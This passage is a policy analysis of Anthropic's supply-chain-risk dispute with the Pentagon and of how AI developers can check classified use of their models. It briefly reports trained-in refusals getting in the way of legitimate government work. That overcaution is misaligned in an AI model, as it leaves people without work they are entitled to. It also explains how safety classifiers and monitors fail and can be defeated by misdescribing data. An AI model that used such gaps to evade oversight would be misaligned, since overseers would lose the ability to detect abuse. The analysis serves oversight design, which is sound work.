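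The episode shows that a developer's general safety rules can get in the way of legitimate government work. It is weaker evidence about the Pentagon's deployment, which used Claude Gov. The Pentagon had also given Anthropic only positive feedback about Claude's performance, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions.

The military operation was the raid on 3 January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic submitted media reports to the appeals court that said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. The record in California did not establish whether the executive who raised the matter was worried about Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use of Claude, and Amodei told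 the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use.

An executive's question to Palantir could not have changed the weights on a classified network, but it might have made a commander less willing to rely on the next model from the executive's company. The majority treated that uncertainty as a supply chain problem, while the California court considered the question too little evidence that the company would commit sabotage.

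The two restrictions Anthropic defended in the negotiations, on surveillance and autonomous warfare, differ from those it trains into Claude. The district court found that these two were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not enforce them technologically. The appeals court said more generally that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks it does not want the model to perform.

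Both descriptions may be accurate. Anthropic may have no way to apply its contract to each military request, but a model trained to respect privacy might still refuse some surveillance tasks. Figures on how often Claude Gov refuses such requests would be a better guide than either description. The Pentagon could get them by testing the model on surveillance tasks its lawyers have already approved.

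Other developers' models also have trained-in behaviour. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivery, whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. If that is true, Anthropic would not have removed the risk by accepting "all lawful uses", and the developers that replaced it could also secretly alter their models.

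The government answered that it no longer trusted Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the appeal, argued more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can create an operational risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage. That is true, but it is a reason to reduce dependence on every developer, and it does not explain why excluding one company would solve the problem.

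### Two definitions of supply chain risk

The courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code grants a power to protect the military's most sensitive systems. Just Security, a legal affairs journal, describes it as a tailored authority to override normal contracting. The Pentagon's other designation used section 4713 of title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

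| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious introduction of an unwanted function, or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious introduction of an unwanted function, data extraction, or other manipulation |
| Harm | Surveillance of a system, or denying, disrupting or degrading its operation | Surveillance of a product or its information, or denying, disrupting or manipulating either |
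| Ruling on Anthropic | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld, 25 September 2026 |

The California court held that section 3252 was aimed at covert acts, such as inserting malicious code, and did not apply to a company that argued openly about its contract terms. According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court had "no quarrel" with this conclusion under the narrower definition but said it did not control the case under the 2018 law.

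The decision under section 4713 depended on the meaning of "manipulate". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read it as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and read "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". On this reading, a company can be a supply chain risk without intending harm. The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition depended on what the company did.

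Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On that reading, the word covers intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. She wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

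The wording gives each side some support. In the majority's favour, Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, and "any person" is plainly wider than "an adversary". But if "manipulate" means "control", it is hard to see why Congress needed to list sabotage and malicious functions before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that Congress's own statements about the threats it had in mind point to a different meaning from the dictionary definition the majority used.

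The broad reading could also cover ordinary products. A mapping program might lock out the 501st user because the agency paid for 500 licences. The company designed the program not to allow a function, for money rather than on principle. The majority's definitions of "manipulate" and "deny" seem to fit this design, though nobody would expect a Secretary to call it a national security risk.

Another part of the statute is supposed to prevent such results. Before excluding a supplier, the agency head must determine that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. In Anthropic's case, the majority accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over the delay and expense of examining how each prime contractor used Claude. If courts apply the requirement this leniently, it will not restrain agencies much.

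CCIA, a technology trade association, says the decision means a law against foreign cyber espionage could be used for coercion in procurement. Its members would benefit from a narrower rule, but Henderson has a similar concern. A developer deciding whether to refuse a Pentagon contract term now has good reason to take the risk seriously.

Section 4713's reference to data extraction matters for read access. A developer that stores an agency's prompts and has staff check them for misuse takes data out of the agency's direct control. If the developer's motive is irrelevant, a future Secretary might argue that this monitoring is a supply chain risk. The Anthropic ruling did not rest on data extraction, and an agency that had agreed to the monitoring would have a weaker case. Still, a developer that wants to review classified prompts for safety reasons would be wise to get the agency's explicit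 consent.

The two courts also disagreed about free speech. The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising its views on military AI. The appeals court found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Lin's ruling therefore depended on more than what Anthropic could do to Claude, and a different court could accept her technical findings and still rule differently.

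### Rehearing and appeals

The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, so it stayed in force throughout the appeal (Metz, 2026, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, and Anthropic filed a second petition challenging that decision (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The September ruling rejected both petitions.

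On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the decision puts US businesses at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

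In the California case, the government had appealed an earlier temporary order to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The August judgment struck down the section 3252 designation, but Lin said the Pentagon may choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. Even if Anthropic won completely in both courts, the Pentagon would not have to use Claude again.

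### Hosted services and the NSA

A developer has much more control over a hosted service than over a delivered model, because it can change the hosted model or close an account at any time. The commercial version of Claude also has safeguards that monitor for harmful use in real time and sometimes intervene. An agency using a hosted service may notice a change only when a familiar task stops working.

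This control can also help the customer. If a hosted model refuses an agency's legitimate work, the developer can adjust the service quickly. On a closed network, removing a trained-in refusal would usually mean bringing in another version and testing it before use.

The government can also cut off a hosted service quickly. On the day of Trump's announcement, GSA said it would immediately suspend all Anthropic models on its USAi platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Department of Homeland Security arranged for its firewalls to block Anthropic's tools.

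The NSA, the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, had started using Anthropic's Mythos model by April, according to news reports that the district court cited. On 23 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the agency had lost access to a newer version.

The loss of access does not show that Anthropic switched anything off. The Pentagon had reaffirmed its designation three weeks earlier, so officials may have been enforcing the government's own ban, which would fit with only parts of the NSA losing access. Anthropic may also have acted, possibly under government orders. DiMolfetta's outlet, Nextgov, reported the same month that Anthropic had suspended its top AI models after a US export control order. The NSA case is therefore better evidence that access to a model can end during a dispute than that a developer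 will cut off an intelligence agency.

An agency that relies on a hosted model needs to plan for the developer withdrawing it and for the agency's own superiors ordering it to stop using the model. The contract can require the developer to give notice before a withdrawal, but this would not help against an order from superiors. A tested alternative from another developer would help in either case, unless the order covered both companies.

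## How a vendor can check use it cannot read

A developer that cannot see an agency's prompts cannot tell whether the agency is keeping to the contract. Anthropic's terms barred mass surveillance of Americans, but the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and would probably have had to learn of a breach from the press. OpenAI and Google have since made agreements, with their own terms, for classified networks. How far a company can check compliance with such terms depends on what the system records, who can see the record and who can act on it.

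### Claude Gov, OpenAI and Google

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the limited monitor in Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts but cannot block the prompts, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The Pentagon could use them, for example by having a security officer sort a month's prompts by score and read the few dozen with the highest scores. It is not publicly known whether anyone did this. Anthropic could not even count the high scores, so it could rely only on the customer's promise.

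In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI criticised other labs for relying mainly on usage policies. Its own agreement, announced on 27 February, has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". OpenAI promises to supply the model only through the cloud, run its own safety stack around it, and keep cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop". Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that the safety stack includes classifiers, small models that monitor a larger one and may block some of its actions. OpenAI says this design lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines.

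The cloud-only term limits the model's use in drones without anybody reading a prompt. If the weights stay in a data centre, nobody can load them onto a drone, so a drone that must keep flying when the enemy jams its radio cannot rely on the model. OpenAI also argues that any fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device. That seems too strong, because a weapon with a good connection could in principle send its camera images to a data centre and act on the reply.

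OpenAI's published terms do not explain how a warning would get from a classified network to the company. Running the model in the cloud doesn't settle this, because a secret cloud region has no link to the operator's commercial network. Suppose a classifier flags a prompt about an American's phone records. The prompt is classified, and the alert may be too, because it reveals what an analyst was working on. If cleared OpenAI employees read the alert inside the classified network, the managers who decide whether to end the contract may not be allowed to know what the employees found. If the Pentagon lets only a daily count of alerts leave the network, the managers will know how many alerts there were but not what caused them. If the alerts stay with the Pentagon, the main difference from Claude Gov is that the classifiers can block a request.

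OpenAI also promises to update the classifiers. A new classifier has to cross the boundary like a new model, though it is usually much smaller. Engineers normally improve a classifier by studying the prompts it got wrong. Here those prompts are classified, so someone with a clearance would have to do the work inside the boundary. The improved classifier would probably have to stay there, for the same reason that a model tuned on secret reports would.

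Some of this was undecided when OpenAI announced the deal. Connie LaRossa, who leads its US national security policy, said days later that the safeguards were "still being negotiated", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. The two sides had a three-month implementation period to work out the technical mechanisms. In July, after that period should have ended, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) was still asking the Pentagon to provide the full terms of its eight classified agreements and to say whether OpenAI's had changed since February.

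The Pentagon's papers leave it unclear whether the signed version of an earlier OpenAI contract asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported on a version with that phrase, which the Pentagon released in a freedom-of-information lawsuit. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted a contract version with the same number as the released text. OpenAI says the released text was a draft and that it had the phrase removed. A government lawyer confirmed that the text was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI may well be right, but the episode is a reason not to assume much about contract terms that neither side has published.

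Google reached its agreement with the Pentagon in late April 2026. A Google representative confirmed it, according to The Next Web, which describes an extension of an existing contract that gives the Pentagon access to Google's software on air-gapped networks. The details come mainly from a report by The Information, a technology news outlet. Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, described the same two terms in a public post, Fortune (2026) reported. His post supports The Information's account, though he may not have seen the contract.

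PYMNTS, a business news site, quotes a clause in the contract in which the two sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", and a lawyer could argue that the oversight condition also applies to surveillance, which would allow mass surveillance under human oversight.

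The filter clause also affects what anyone could learn from monitoring. If Google makes a surveillance filter less sensitive at officials' request, alarms will fall even if nobody has changed how they use the model. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement | Google's agreement |
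|---|---|---|---|
| What the system records | Risk scores for prompts | Probably classifier alerts; OpenAI has not described the records | Not public |
| Who can see the record | Not Anthropic; presumably the Pentagon or its contractors | Perhaps OpenAI's cleared staff, but the published terms don't specify | Not public |
| Who can act | The Pentagon. Anthropic can only enforce its contract | OpenAI can change the safety stack or end the contract after a breach | The Pentagon can have filters changed. Google cannot veto lawful operations |

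### Why someone has to read the flagged prompts

Suppose officials send 1,000,000 prompts in a month, and 10 of them break the contract. Suppose also that a classifier catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. It will catch about 10 violations (0.99 × 10 = 9.9) and raise about 1,000 false alarms (0.001 × 999,990), so only about 1% of its alarms will be real (9.9 / 1,009.9). These figures are invented, but any classifier that looks for something very rare will have this problem.

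Blocking every flagged prompt would stop about 100 legitimate requests for each violation, and if the developer treated every flag as a breach of contract, it would be wrong about 99% of the time. Somebody therefore has to read the flagged prompts to find out which ones are violations.

The classifier still makes that job much easier. An inspector who read the 1,010 flagged prompts would see nearly all of the violations, while one who read 1,000 prompts at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any. Reading the flagged prompts at five minutes each would take about 84 hours, or roughly two weeks' work for one person.

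A developer that received only the number of alarms would learn very little. In a month with no violations, the classifier would still raise about 1,000 alarms, and chance alone would typically move the total up or down by about 30. Ten violations would be too few to notice against this variation, but 5,000 would clearly show, raising the total to about 5,900. A count can therefore reveal a large surveillance programme but not an official looking up an ex-wife. Even a jump to 5,900 might have an innocent explanation, such as a new unit whose ordinary foreign intelligence work resembles what the contract forbids.

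A better classifier would help. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.001%, there would be about 10 false alarms and half of all alarms would be real. The agency could also run a second classifier on whatever the first one flagged, but two classifiers that see the same text tend to make the same mistakes.

The text may also lack the fact that decides whether a use is allowed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued this in a leaked memo described by The Decoder. A model lacks information about whether a human will review its answer, whether the data concerns Americans and how the agency obtained it, and a user can often defeat the safeguards by misdescribing the data. Amodei judged that in military use such measures were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He wrote the memo hours after the Pentagon had dropped his company for a rival and later apologised for it, Fortune (2026)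 reported in March. The percentages are plainly a guess, but the technical argument is sound.

For example, an analyst might ask a model to list every phone that spent last night at 12 addresses and say where each one went in the morning. This may be routine foreign intelligence if the addresses are in Syria, but the contract may forbid it if they are in Ohio. The prompt might contain only device numbers and coordinates, or the analyst might have labelled American data as Syrian. A human reviewer would do no better than the classifier without a way to look up where the data came from. A 99% detection rate looks optimistic for such violations.

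The integrator may be better able to check, because its software fetches the files and can identify which database they came from. According to Amodei's memo, Palantir offered both Anthropic and OpenAI a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses. Amodei dismissed it as a way to placate unhappy employees. He may have been right about the offer, but a rule against sending a particular database of Americans' records to the model would be easier to enforce in the integrator's software than in the developer's classifier. However, the integrator works for the agency, which could ask it to remove the rule.

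### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft, acting as a cloud operator, cut off some services to an intelligence unit of Israel's military without reading the unit's data. The case gives some idea of what a company can work out from its own records.

Employees and the press had been asking for months whether Israel's military was using Microsoft's technology against civilians in Gaza. Microsoft reviewed documents and interviewed dozens of employees. On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

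On 6 August The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's military intelligence was storing Palestinians' phone calls in a segregated part of Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Straight Arrow News' *‘A million calls an hour’*, the system could handle up to a million calls an hour. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second inquiry, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants.

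The investigators used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These contained evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of The Guardian's report. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had never accessed the ministry's content. On 25 September he announced that Microsoft had disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. He identified the customer only as "a unit" of the ministry. *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) identified it as Unit 8200 and reported that Microsoft had told Israeli officials the unit had violated the company's terms.

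Business records were useful here because the programme was so large. Millions of recordings take up a lot of storage, which the customer has to pay for. But Microsoft could not tell from a storage bill that the files were civilians' phone calls. It learned that from The Guardian, and Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. The earlier inquiry, which had no such specific allegation to work from, had found no breach.

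The Decoder criticised the inquiry's final report because nobody had examined the contents of the military data, which does leave some doubt about exactly what the unit stored. Microsoft dealt with the doubt partly by asking the customer. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was within the terms. Asking is a sensible way to handle a possible false alarm without reading the data, since a customer with an innocent explanation has a strong reason to give it. It would work less well if the explanation were classified and the people asking had no clearance.

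Microsoft's decision may not have stopped the surveillance. According to the news agency JNS, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 quickly moved the data off the Dutch servers after the first story, reportedly to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft announced the cut-off seven weeks after that story.

Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, cites the case as evidence that companies may use "kill switches" to limit state surveillance. This evidence applies to cloud operators more than to model developers. Microsoft ran the machines, sent the bills and could close the account. A developer whose model runs on an air-gapped network can do none of these things and may see only the total number of tokens used. If officials used the model to summarise the private messages of 20 Americans, that total would hardly change.

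### Cleared reviewers on site

OpenAI has promised cleared staff who would work for it inside the boundary, where they could read flagged prompts without sending them outside. The published terms do not specify whether these staff may read prompts, and there is no public account of how they work in practice.

The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) questioned how a few experts could oversee a department with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians. The department's size is less of an obstacle than it appears. If staff wrote 30 million prompts on GenAI.mil in its first five months, consistent with the Pentagon's "tens of millions", the classifier in the example would raise about 6,000 alarms a month. Three or four full-time reviewers could read them. Classified use is probably smaller, but it is divided into compartments, and reviewers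 would need permission for each compartment they checked.

A reviewer's independence is harder to secure. The Pentagon decides who has a need to know, so it can keep a reviewer away from the programmes most likely to break the rules. A reviewer who finds a violation can discuss the details only with cleared people, many of whom work for the department she is checking. A contractor's employee would also have less protection than a general, and a former Pentagon official asked The Intercept whether even a one-star general could raise a serious problem without the Defense Secretary moving him to another post.

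Reviewers may also sympathise with the people they check. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* reports that Microsoft's inquiry examined how employees in Tel Aviv "experienced conflicting loyalties" between the company and the military, and found that several who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still reservists in it. Microsoft has since said it will review how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. American companies are likely to face similar conflicts of loyalty at home, because many people who already hold clearances have worked for the military or the intelligence agencies.

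The developer and the agency could agree in advance on a short unclassified message that a reviewer may send to the developer's headquarters, for example that she has found a serious breach and the agency has not corrected it within 30 days. This would reveal nothing about the operation but would give the developer grounds to act. OpenAI's published terms do not provide for such a message.

### Sealed logs

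A sealed log would record every prompt and answer in a form that nobody can read in normal use or secretly alter. The techniques are old, but OpenAI's published terms do not mention such a log, so its use in classified AI systems is best treated as a proposal.

The software encrypts each prompt and answer and adds them to the log. It then calculates a hash fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so each fingerprint depends on everything before it. Once a day, the agency sends the latest fingerprint, 64 characters long, to the developer or another outside party. If someone later changes an entry, the fingerprints from that entry onward will change too and will no longer match the copies held outside. The agency and an inspector could each hold half of the decryption key, so neither could open the log alone.

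The outside party learns almost nothing from the fingerprints, so they are easier to release than a count of alerts. They create a small security problem because a fingerprint looks like random characters, and a cross-domain guard cannot distinguish a genuine one from a few stolen words encoded to look like one. A second machine inside the boundary could check each fingerprint by recalculating it before release.

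A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has changed the log, but not that the log is complete, because officials could run another copy of the model without logging its use. Confidential computing is a partial remedy because it would let the developer release the key to its weights only to software that keeps the log, but the known hardware attacks would remain a danger.

Even a complete log can reveal abuse only if someone opens it, so the parties would have to agree on who could demand that and on what evidence. If the agency's consent were always required, it could refuse. If a court or inspector could order the log opened, the agency would know that an investigator might later read it, which could deter some abuses even in years when nobody did.

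### Independent inspectors

An inspector independent of both the developer and the agency's operational staff could read flagged prompts and look up where the data came from. US officials already have some of the necessary powers. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, have cleared staff and a legal right to records, and the congressional intelligence committees oversee classified programmes. A permanent programme to inspect how agencies use commercial AI models and report to the developers would be new.

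The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate and recommend changes but cannot order a commander to stop using a model. By law, the Secretary can block an investigation that requires access to intelligence or sensitive operational plans if he considers this necessary for national security, although Congress must then receive an explanation. Disputes over military AI are most likely to involve these subjects.

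An inspector would also need technical help. She would have to know the classifier's settings, test it with planted violations to measure how many it misses, and check that the logs cover every copy of the model. Cleared staff from the developer could do some of this work without deciding whether a use was lawful.

The contract could allow the developer to end the agreement if the inspector reports a serious breach that the agency has failed to correct. The developer could then act on a one-sentence finding without reading any prompts. The Pentagon might still resist, because it could lose a model in the middle of an operation on the basis of another official's judgement. A delay before termination, or a right to keep using the installed version for a fixed period, would reduce that risk.

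## Failures of staff controls and government approval

Government reviewers can vet only the people they know about. For nearly a decade, engineers in China helped maintain the cloud systems that Microsoft runs for the Pentagon. Top Pentagon officials say they did not know this until ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported it in July 2025. The government had formally approved these systems, and the engineers could influence them without a stolen password or a software flaw.

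### Digital escorts

The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft worked around this rule with "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered commands for engineers abroad. The engineers decided how to repair or update a system and sent the escorts instructions. Because the engineers never logged in, formally only Americans had access.

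The systems held IL4 and IL5 data, including information directly related to military operations, according to The Washington Times (2025). GenAI.mil opened five months after Microsoft said it had ended the practice.

Many escorts knew far less about the systems than the engineers they were supervising. *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Burke, 2025) quotes an escort as saying "we really can't tell" whether work is malicious. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, told ProPublica that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" secretly did something harmful, escorts who ran it "would have no idea".

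The engineers in China therefore had a form of control access through another person's account. Judging by how remote repairs usually work, they may also have had some read access. An engineer who cannot see a machine has to ask the escort what its error messages and logs contain, and the logs of an AI service may contain prompts.

Microsoft maintains that it told the Pentagon about the programme, but the security plan it submitted in 2025, which ProPublica obtained, does not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China. Microsoft may still have told someone. It says it informed Justice Department officials about its foreign engineers before 2020, but acknowledges leaving them out of that department's written plan. An official who authorizes a system relies largely on the written plan, so a predecessor's conversation from years earlier is of little help.

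Three days after the story appeared, Microsoft announced that its China-based teams no longer supported Pentagon clouds. ProPublica reported that Hegseth, the Secretary of War, later sent the company a "letter of concern" about a "breach of trust" and opened an investigation into whether any of the engineers had compromised national security. He also ordered an outside audit of the programme, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Microsoft defended the programme as "tightly monitored" and said its escorts were trained to protect sensitive data.

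There is no public evidence that any of the engineers stole data or planted harmful code, but this is only moderately reassuring. The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked in December 2025 how the department's inquiries were going, and a harmful script would look like an American's work unless the logs record which engineer was behind each command.

### The rules since September 2025

The Pentagon revised its cloud security guide in September 2025. Only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" may now work on its cloud systems, and escorts must be technically qualified in whatever they give access to. ProPublica reports that cloud providers must also log the identities of the escort and the engineer, the engineer's country of origin, the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

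This is looser than what Hegseth had called for in July, when he wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain Pentagon systems. An engineer in Poland can apparently still direct an escort. Requiring qualified escorts may improve security more than restricting engineers' nationality, because it addresses the weakness Erickson described. It could also be expensive, since an escort who understands a system well enough to judge a repair could often do the repair herself.

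The logs should help investigators after an incident, but an entry showing that an escort ran "fix_servers.sh" is useful only if somebody kept a copy of the script.

Congress then added a ban to the annual defence authorization act, which became law on 18 December 2025. The ban is in section 1692, according to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025). It covers both direct and indirect access, even when a US citizen supervises the work, so Microsoft could not revive the escort system for anyone the section covers. The Pentagon must also review its existing cloud contracts for violations.

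Summaries of the law disagree about whom it covers. GovWin IQ, writing before the president signed the bill, describes a ban on citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other designated countries. Nextgov/FCW's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people "physically located in certain nations". A ban based on citizenship would cover a Chinese citizen who works for Microsoft in Seattle but not an American engineer living in Shanghai, and a ban based on location would do the reverse. A cloud operator should therefore check its staff against the statute itself.

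The law required Hegseth to brief Congress on the changes by 1 June 2026 and then annually for three years. In March the Pentagon's inspector general began auditing access by contractors in countries of concern (DoD Office of Inspector General, *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors*, 2026). The auditors will learn more if they compare the companies' staff lists with the logs, because the companies' own documents omitted the foreign engineers last time.

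### Evidence on insiders

Screening engineers by country has a sensible basis, because Chinese law gives officials broad authority to collect data and even an honest engineer in China may have no choice but to cooperate. But a nationality rule does not protect against a cleared American who takes a bribe, or who makes a serious mistake and hides it.

There is little public evidence on how often vendors' staff misuse their access to government systems. The escort case shows that engineers had an opportunity to misuse their access, but not that any of them did. The small number of public cases is a poor guide to the real number, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about such incidents and the government may classify the ones on secret networks.

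Catching an insider may also require information that no single organisation has. A cloud operator can see that an engineer has copied an unusual number of files, while the government may know that a foreign intelligence service has approached him. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies. Some executives told DiMolfetta that the help is often one-sided. If the executives are right, an operator may have to decide whether to suspend an engineer without knowing what the government knows about him.

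### How FedRAMP approved GCC High

Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a version of Microsoft's office software, including email and Teams, for sensitive government data. FedRAMP, the program that vets commercial cloud services for government use, authorized it on 26 December 2024. Shortly before, its reviewers had written that they had a "lack of confidence in assessing the system’s overall security posture". In 2026, ProPublica reconstructed the five-year review from internal memos, emails, minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

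The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after an assessment firm evaluated it. The department required that only US citizens maintain the service unless it granted a waiver, and its specialists believed GCC High could meet its security needs. FedRAMP received the product that April, and its rules let agencies keep deploying it during the review.

FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams of how data moves through each service and where it is encrypted. When data travels between servers, a machine may decrypt it along the way to scan, sort or convert it, and an intruder at that point could read it. Microsoft said diagrams for every service would be too challenging, so the reviewers asked it to begin with email. After some months, the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not specify where data is encrypted and decrypted.

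By October 2023 the reviewers had spent 480 hours on the product and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft. They still did not have the diagrams they wanted, even for email. Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's acting head, ended the review and told Microsoft that it would have to start again. Microsoft objected, and at a meeting that December the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sided with the company. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says the hiring had nothing to do with the approval.

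A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which set the diagrams aside and looked at other evidence. It finished reviewing only two of the many services, email and Teams, and found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. The team still recommended approval with conditions, because a refusal "would impact multiple agencies" that already used the product. FedRAMP attached a report to warn agencies about the deficiencies and about risks it could not assess.

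Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" and fixed problems where possible, and that it had since met the conditions of the approval. It also said that FedRAMP never sent it the 2024 findings. John Bergin, who represented the company in the review, complained that there was no standard for the drawings, so "there was always something missing". GSA, which houses FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High but said the programme had since strengthened its oversight.

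Bergin's complaint is partly reasonable, since a company cannot easily satisfy an unwritten requirement. But reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail, and FedRAMP did eventually give Microsoft a template. The second team did not insist on the diagrams and still could not vouch for the product, which is harder for Microsoft to explain.

The known failure with GCC High concerns staff. In 2025 Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that China-based engineers had been servicing the product, despite the department's citizenship rule. The department's own evaluation, the assessment firm's and most of FedRAMP's had missed this or left it out. Microsoft has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems. ProPublica's account does not describe any theft of data from GCC High.

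The long review also made refusal steadily harder. Each agency that adopted GCC High while FedRAMP was asking questions became a reason to approve it, and defence contractors adopted it too. The government can remove an established product if senior officials insist, as the Pentagon did with Claude in 2026, but that took months and a direct order, and a reviewer in a small office has much less power than a Secretary of War.

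### What an authorization certifies

The official who authorizes a system learns about its risks mostly through other people.

| Reviewer | What the reviewer examines | What the reviewer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Private assessment firm | The provider's documents, controls and demonstrations | That the provider has shown it the real system and left nothing important out |
| FedRAMP | The documents from the provider and the assessment firm | That these match the service as it runs |
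| The agency's authorizing official | The same documents, and the risk to the agency's own data | Often the two earlier reviews, because few agencies have the staff to repeat them |

The cloud provider hires and pays the assessment firm. FedRAMP knew that this might discourage candour and encouraged firms to pass on concerns in private. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two firms, Coalfire and Kratos, privately raised concerns about GCC High, saying it was "difficult to impossible" to get what they needed from Microsoft. Kratos stands by its recommendation of the product and denies that it would approve one it could not fully vet. Coalfire declined to comment. If the former reviewer is right, FedRAMP heard doubts that agencies would not have found in the formal assessment.

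A provider's employee can also deceive the assessors directly. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former employee of Accenture, a consulting company. It accuses her of hiding a cloud platform's weaknesses from the assessors and telling colleagues to conceal the platform's true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter itself.

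The government has changed its position on how much FedRAMP should verify. A 2024 White House memorandum called for an expert programme that could "analyze and validate the security claims" of cloud providers. GSA now says FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves.

Agencies have not always read that information. In 2023, the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials who authorized commercial clouds had not reviewed all the required documents, so their organisations might be unaware of known vulnerabilities (Nextgov/FCW, *Pentagon didn't check risks before authorizing cloud services, watchdog finds*, 2023). The Army and Navy agreed to re-evaluate the authorizations. The Air Force agreed only to update its guidance (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2023). An agency can therefore assume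 that FedRAMP has already made a judgement that FedRAMP leaves to the agency.

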